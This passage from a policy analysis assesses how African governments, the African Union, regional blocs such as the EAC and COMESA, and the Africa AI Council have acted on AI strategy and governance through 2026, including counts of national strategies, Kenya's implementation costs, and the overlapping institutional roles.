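The figure of 17 comes from the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which lists adopted strategies as of April 2026. The list has 18 entries, but two are for Zimbabwe (2023 and 2026). The OECD also counts Lesotho both as an adopter and as a country still developing a strategy, so a strict count would be 16. It lists South Africa, Togo and Uganda only as countries with a strategy in development or a policy framework.

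Other counts differ a lot. iAfrica reported nine formal strategies in mid-2025 and nine more in progress. Intelpoint's *Only 16 African countries have launched national AI strategies* gives 16 launched strategies for July 2025. The Global Center on AI Governance's undated *African countries are racing to create AI strategies* lists at least eight adopted and five in draft or development.

Part of the difference comes from what each source counts as a strategy. Rwanda's text is officially a policy, and South Africa has a policy framework. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (June 2026), the legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u avoided the problem by referring to "over a dozen" states with AI policies "of some sort or another".

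Sources also disagree about when a strategy is finished. The OECD dates Nigeria's to 2025. *Understanding Africa's AI governance landscape*, an article in the Gambian newspaper The Point, dates it to 2024, and Techpoint Africa treats Nigeria as still drafting. Intelpoint lists Nigeria both as drafting a strategy and as having launched one. The Point article also includes a strategy that Namibia published in early 2025, which the OECD leaves out. Adding it would bring the total to 18.

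Between five and nine countries have adopted their first AI strategy since July 2024, based on the OECD's dates. Five did so in 2025: Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya and Nigeria. Ethiopia, Mauritania and Zambia adopted theirs in 2024, possibly before the African Union's ministers met in Accra, and Zimbabwe's date is uncertain. Including Ghana and Tunisia would bring the total to eleven, but the OECD dates their strategies to 2023 and 2022, although the African Union did not include either country in its six.

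### Kenya, Nigeria, Gabon and South Africa

Kenya is the furthest along of these four. Its government published the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) in March 2025 and released an implementation roadmap on 31 December. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap*, lists the roadmap as "under deliberation", so it may still change.

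Kenya's government needs at least KSh152 billion to carry out its national AI strategy by 2030, half of it for digital infrastructure, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*. This figure is a cost estimate, although the headline calls it a budget. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* converts it to about $1.18 billion and reports that the government has not fully worked out how to pay for the strategy. Spread over 2025–2030, the cost is about $197 million a year, almost as much as the AU's regular budget.

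Kenya's AI strategy also refers explicitly to the AU's continental AI agenda, according to Inside Privacy's analysis, *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025–2030*.

According to CIPIT's *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026), Kenya already has a National AI Steering Committee, chaired by the communications ministry, and a Standing Cabinet Committee on AI. The draft AI policy of July 2026 would add a national council, and a bill in the Senate would add an AI Commissioner and an advisory committee. Kenyans have debated whether the bill should wait until the policy is final. Waiting seems sensible, because the two could otherwise create competing regulators.

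In Nigeria, developers are building Atlas, a language model for the country's three main languages and Nigerian-accented English. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) found momentum in Nigeria but no enforceable AI laws or measurable oversight.

Gabon was still finalising its 2026–2030 AI strategy on 30 November 2026, near the end of the first year the strategy covers. Officials and development partners had already reviewed the draft (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*).

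South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026, and the communications department published it on 13 April for 60 days of public comment, according to a briefing by 1906 RebLabs (2026). Techpoint Africa finds that the country's approach mostly matches the AU's priorities but works through existing systems instead of a new law.

For Nigeria, Gabon and South Africa, neither a dedicated AI budget nor an explicit reference to the continental strategy is confirmed.

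### Adopted strategies and working institutions

Few African governments had a dedicated, multi-year AI budget in October 2025, according to Tech Labari. Most relied on donors or on general technology budgets, which officials can easily divert to other uses. Most strategies also lacked indicators or a reporting system, which will make the AU's monitoring harder.

Ghana's AI strategy covers 2023–2033, but Techpoint Africa found the government still struggling with implementation and governance nearly two years into the rollout. Yilma and Mutung'u report that some other countries have not set up or funded the institutions meant to carry out their strategies. They cite data protection as a precedent, where many African countries passed laws but then failed to appoint a regulator or give it enough money.

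A 2026 index, covered in Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns*, attributes the differences between countries to administrative, technical and financial capacity rather than political ambition. If this is right, a PSC request to go faster will achieve little without staff and money. Rwanda is an encouraging case because it has set up a Responsible AI Office under its national policy.

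### Whether the continental strategy caused the growth

Most of the growth in African AI policies probably coincided with the AU strategy, although the OECD reports that governments had been writing them at an increasing pace since 2020. Mauritius finished its AI strategy in 2018, and Kenya set up a task force on AI and blockchain the same year.

In July 2024, an African Union annex listed ten countries that had taken "significant steps" towards AI policies and institutions but had no stand-alone strategy. Four of the nine possible new adopters were on that list: Ethiopia, Kenya, Mauritania and Nigeria. Given that earlier progress, they would probably have finished their strategies without the AU.

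The AU may have had more influence in Côte d'Ivoire, Lesotho, Libya, Zambia and Zimbabwe, which were not on that list. But their absence is only weak evidence of this, because a government can begin drafting without the AU noticing. Governments also had help and encouragement from elsewhere. UNESCO, for example, has supported AI readiness assessments in Tanzania and Uganda, which both countries are using to write their strategies.

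The AU's influence on content is more plausible. Kenya's reference to the continental agenda suggests that Kenya wanted its strategy to fit with the AU's. It does not show that Kenya would have written a different strategy, or none, if the AU had not acted.

### The regional economic communities

The East African Community (EAC) has done more on AI than the other blocs documented here. Its ministers' declaration of 1 April 2026 supports national AI policies that fit a common regional framework, and proposes an EAC AI Alliance and a regional centre of excellence for emerging technologies. Agaba reported that member states promised to build AI systems for languages such as Kiswahili, train them on East African data and store them on infrastructure in the region.

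The draft EAC strategy covers 2026–2031. The bloc's science and technology commission, EASTECO, led the drafting with German support. Experts from all eight member states reviewed the text at a two-day workshop in Kampala in May 2026. Okitela reports in *EAC regional validation meeting discusses AI strategy implementation* that the organisers also expected a roadmap with responsibilities, timelines and indicative costs. The AU has not yet published such a roadmap for its own strategy.

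ITWeb's *East Africa validates regional AI strategy* reported that the bloc had validated the draft, meaning that experts had agreed on it but ministers still had to adopt it. EAC Germany's *EAC in the Global AI Discourse* (2026) prematurely called validation "a transition from ambition to implementation". Six months later, Whitehead reported that the draft was still before ministers.

The EAC's ministers approved an introductory AI module for university students in every subject. They told member states to "consider" adding it to degree programmes, according to The Observer's *EAC ministers approve AI module for university students* (2026). Universities therefore don't have to teach it, but the module is finished and ready to use. Few other measures taken since July 2024 are.

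COMESA, a trade bloc of 21 states in eastern and southern Africa, began consultations on national AI strategies in July 2026. *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that it started with Kenya and Zambia. Both countries had already adopted strategies and may have useful experience to share, but members without one need the help more. COMESA aims to harmonise policies, standards and regulations. By December it was still developing its frameworks, according to *Comesa member States moot harmonised AI framework* (Waitathu).

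Kenya belongs to both COMESA and the EAC, so its officials may soon have to reconcile two regional frameworks with the continental one. It is unclear how far ECOWAS and SADC have got with their own frameworks.

### The Addis Ababa dialogue and the AU Champion

In May 2025 the African Union Commission, the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, held a High-Level Policy Dialogue on AI in Addis Ababa. According to the African Union's press release *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025), participants from more than 40 African countries issued a communiqué declaring AI a strategic priority and promised to develop infrastructure, datasets, computing power and skills together. The press release gives no sums or deadlines for these promises.

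Lerato Mataboge, the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, pointed out that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received over 83% of funding for African AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025. A continental strategy that only attracted more funding distributed the same way could widen the gap between AU members.

The Executive Council had asked the AUC to organise an African conference on AI in 2025, and the dialogue is the closest known match. The African Union promised to hold a second edition at its February 2026 summit. Two months later, the PSC acknowledged the 2025 dialogue in its communiqué but did not mention a second, which is weak evidence that the AU did not hold one.

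At the February summit, the AU Assembly designated Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, as AU Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health. An AU champion is a serving leader who promotes a subject among other leaders, so the role is mainly political. Abiy could be useful if he persuades other governments to fund their strategies. The PSC supports his efforts but did not list any tasks for him.

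### The Advisory Group and the Africa AI Council

The AU Advisory Group on AI originated in a Peace and Security Council meeting in June 2024, a month before ministers adopted the continental strategy. According to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*, the group assesses how AI affects peace, security and governance in Africa and advises on subjects such as military ethics, misinformation, cybersecurity and early warning of conflict. Its members represent Africa's regions, AU departments, the UN and think tanks. They report every six months and serve four-year terms, which the African Union Commission can renew.

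The group does the job of the expert group on peace and security that the strategy calls for. By April 2026 it had made progress on a policy brief but had not finished a larger study.

The Africa AI Council has a much broader economic remit, making recommendations on infrastructure, data, markets, talent, investment and governance. Smart Africa, the alliance that runs it, named the 15 members in November 2025. According to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), the selectors received more than 400 applications. Seven members are technology ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight include managers from Google, Microsoft, Orange and the Gates Foundation, along with African researchers and entrepreneurs.

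Safety is not one of the six themes, although it could come under governance. Before Smart Africa chose the council's members, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) called for the council to set up a working group on safety and security, followed by a permanent regional task force. The paper argued that few African countries could build this expertise quickly enough alone. Its case is strong because a shared team could test AI systems in African languages for many governments at once. But a council with several members from technology companies would need to keep such a team independent of the firms whose products it tests.

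The Africa AI Council first met in person in Barcelona in March 2026, during a telecoms trade fair. Smart Africa reported progress on policy, training and partnerships, according to *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026). The article describes no specific decision, document or programme.

### What the Peace and Security Council asked for in April 2026

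The PSC met at ministerial level on 16 April 2026, with a little over eight months of Phase I left. In its communiqué, the African Union Peace and Security Council welcomed the continental strategy and asked member states to "accelerate its implementation", including by writing national strategies. The communiqué also contains several pieces of unfinished business:

- The AUC is to "expedite" a Common African Position on AI and its impact on peace, security, democracy and development.
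- The AUC is also to speed up the study on the same subject.
- The AUC is to "explore" setting up an African Centre of Excellence on AI.
- National AI centres should form an African network, which the PSC "encourages".

The PSC's wording on the centre of excellence is especially cautious. It gave an instruction only to explore one, whereas the strategy had planned for the AU to designate several by the end of 2026. The PSC may have a separate, larger institution in mind, but its instruction does not count as a designation.

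The AU's lack of a common position matters for international negotiations. UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance less than three months after the PSC meeting. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, sees the continental strategy as a way for African states to coordinate before negotiations reach their final stages. If the AU settles its position only after other countries have agreed on the main terms, it loses most of the benefit of coordinating.

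### The advisory board and the safety conference

It is unconfirmed whether the AUC has created the AI advisory board due in Phase I or held the annual conference on AI safety and security. No known body or event clearly qualifies as either. The AU Advisory Group could become the board, but its current remit excludes most of the strategy's subjects, including farming, schools and start-ups. The Africa AI Council covers more of the economic subjects, but it belongs to Smart Africa rather than the AUC. The Addis Ababa dialogue covered AI development and regulation in general, so it is hard to count it as the first safety conference.

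### Fragmentation and its benefits

At least five bodies or offices now have a continent-wide role in AI:

| Body or office | Where it sits | Role |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | AU | Coordinates the continental strategy |
| AUDA-NEPAD | AU | Leads implementation, according to its own roadmap |
| AU Advisory Group on AI | AU, with the PSC's secretariat | Advises on peace, security and governance |
| AU Champion | Designated by the AU Assembly | Promotes AI and digital health politically |
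| Africa AI Council | Smart Africa | Makes recommendations and coordinates work on the Kigali declaration |

A further body, the Africa Public Interest AI Council, is to advise governments on public participation, local languages and data ownership, according to Njaaga, in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*

In June 2026, Amani Africa, an Addis Ababa research organisation that follows the PSC, warned of "policy fragmentation within the AU system". Its paper *From Optimism to AI Realism* (Dersso and Habu, 2026) calls for one AI governance framework across all AU institutions, based on existing African law on human rights, data protection and cybersecurity. Dersso and Habu give no example of two AU bodies issuing conflicting rules, so this is a warning about what may happen. They also want the PSC to pay more attention to autonomous weapons, the energy and water that data centres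 use, job losses and biometric surveillance. With so many bodies at work, each could assume that another is dealing with these subjects.

However, there is a good case for some overlap. The Africa AI Council brings together ministers who can take a proposal to their own cabinets, companies that own computing infrastructure, and a foundation that can pay for projects. The AUC is short of staff and money and would struggle to assemble such a group alone. Smart Africa is also outside the AU, so it can create new bodies despite the AU's moratorium on them.

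Overlap is mostly harmless when the bodies only give advice, since a government can listen to several advisers, but it causes more problems when they coordinate work. The AUC coordinates the continental strategy and the Africa AI Council coordinates work on the Kigali declaration. The two texts cover many of the same topics, so a ministry could end up sending similar plans and progress reports to both.

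The single framework that Dersso and Habu propose would not solve this, because it would apply to AU institutions and not to Smart Africa. The AUC has other ways to influence the council. It helped choose the council's members, and the AU's infrastructure and energy commissioner sits on Smart Africa's board.
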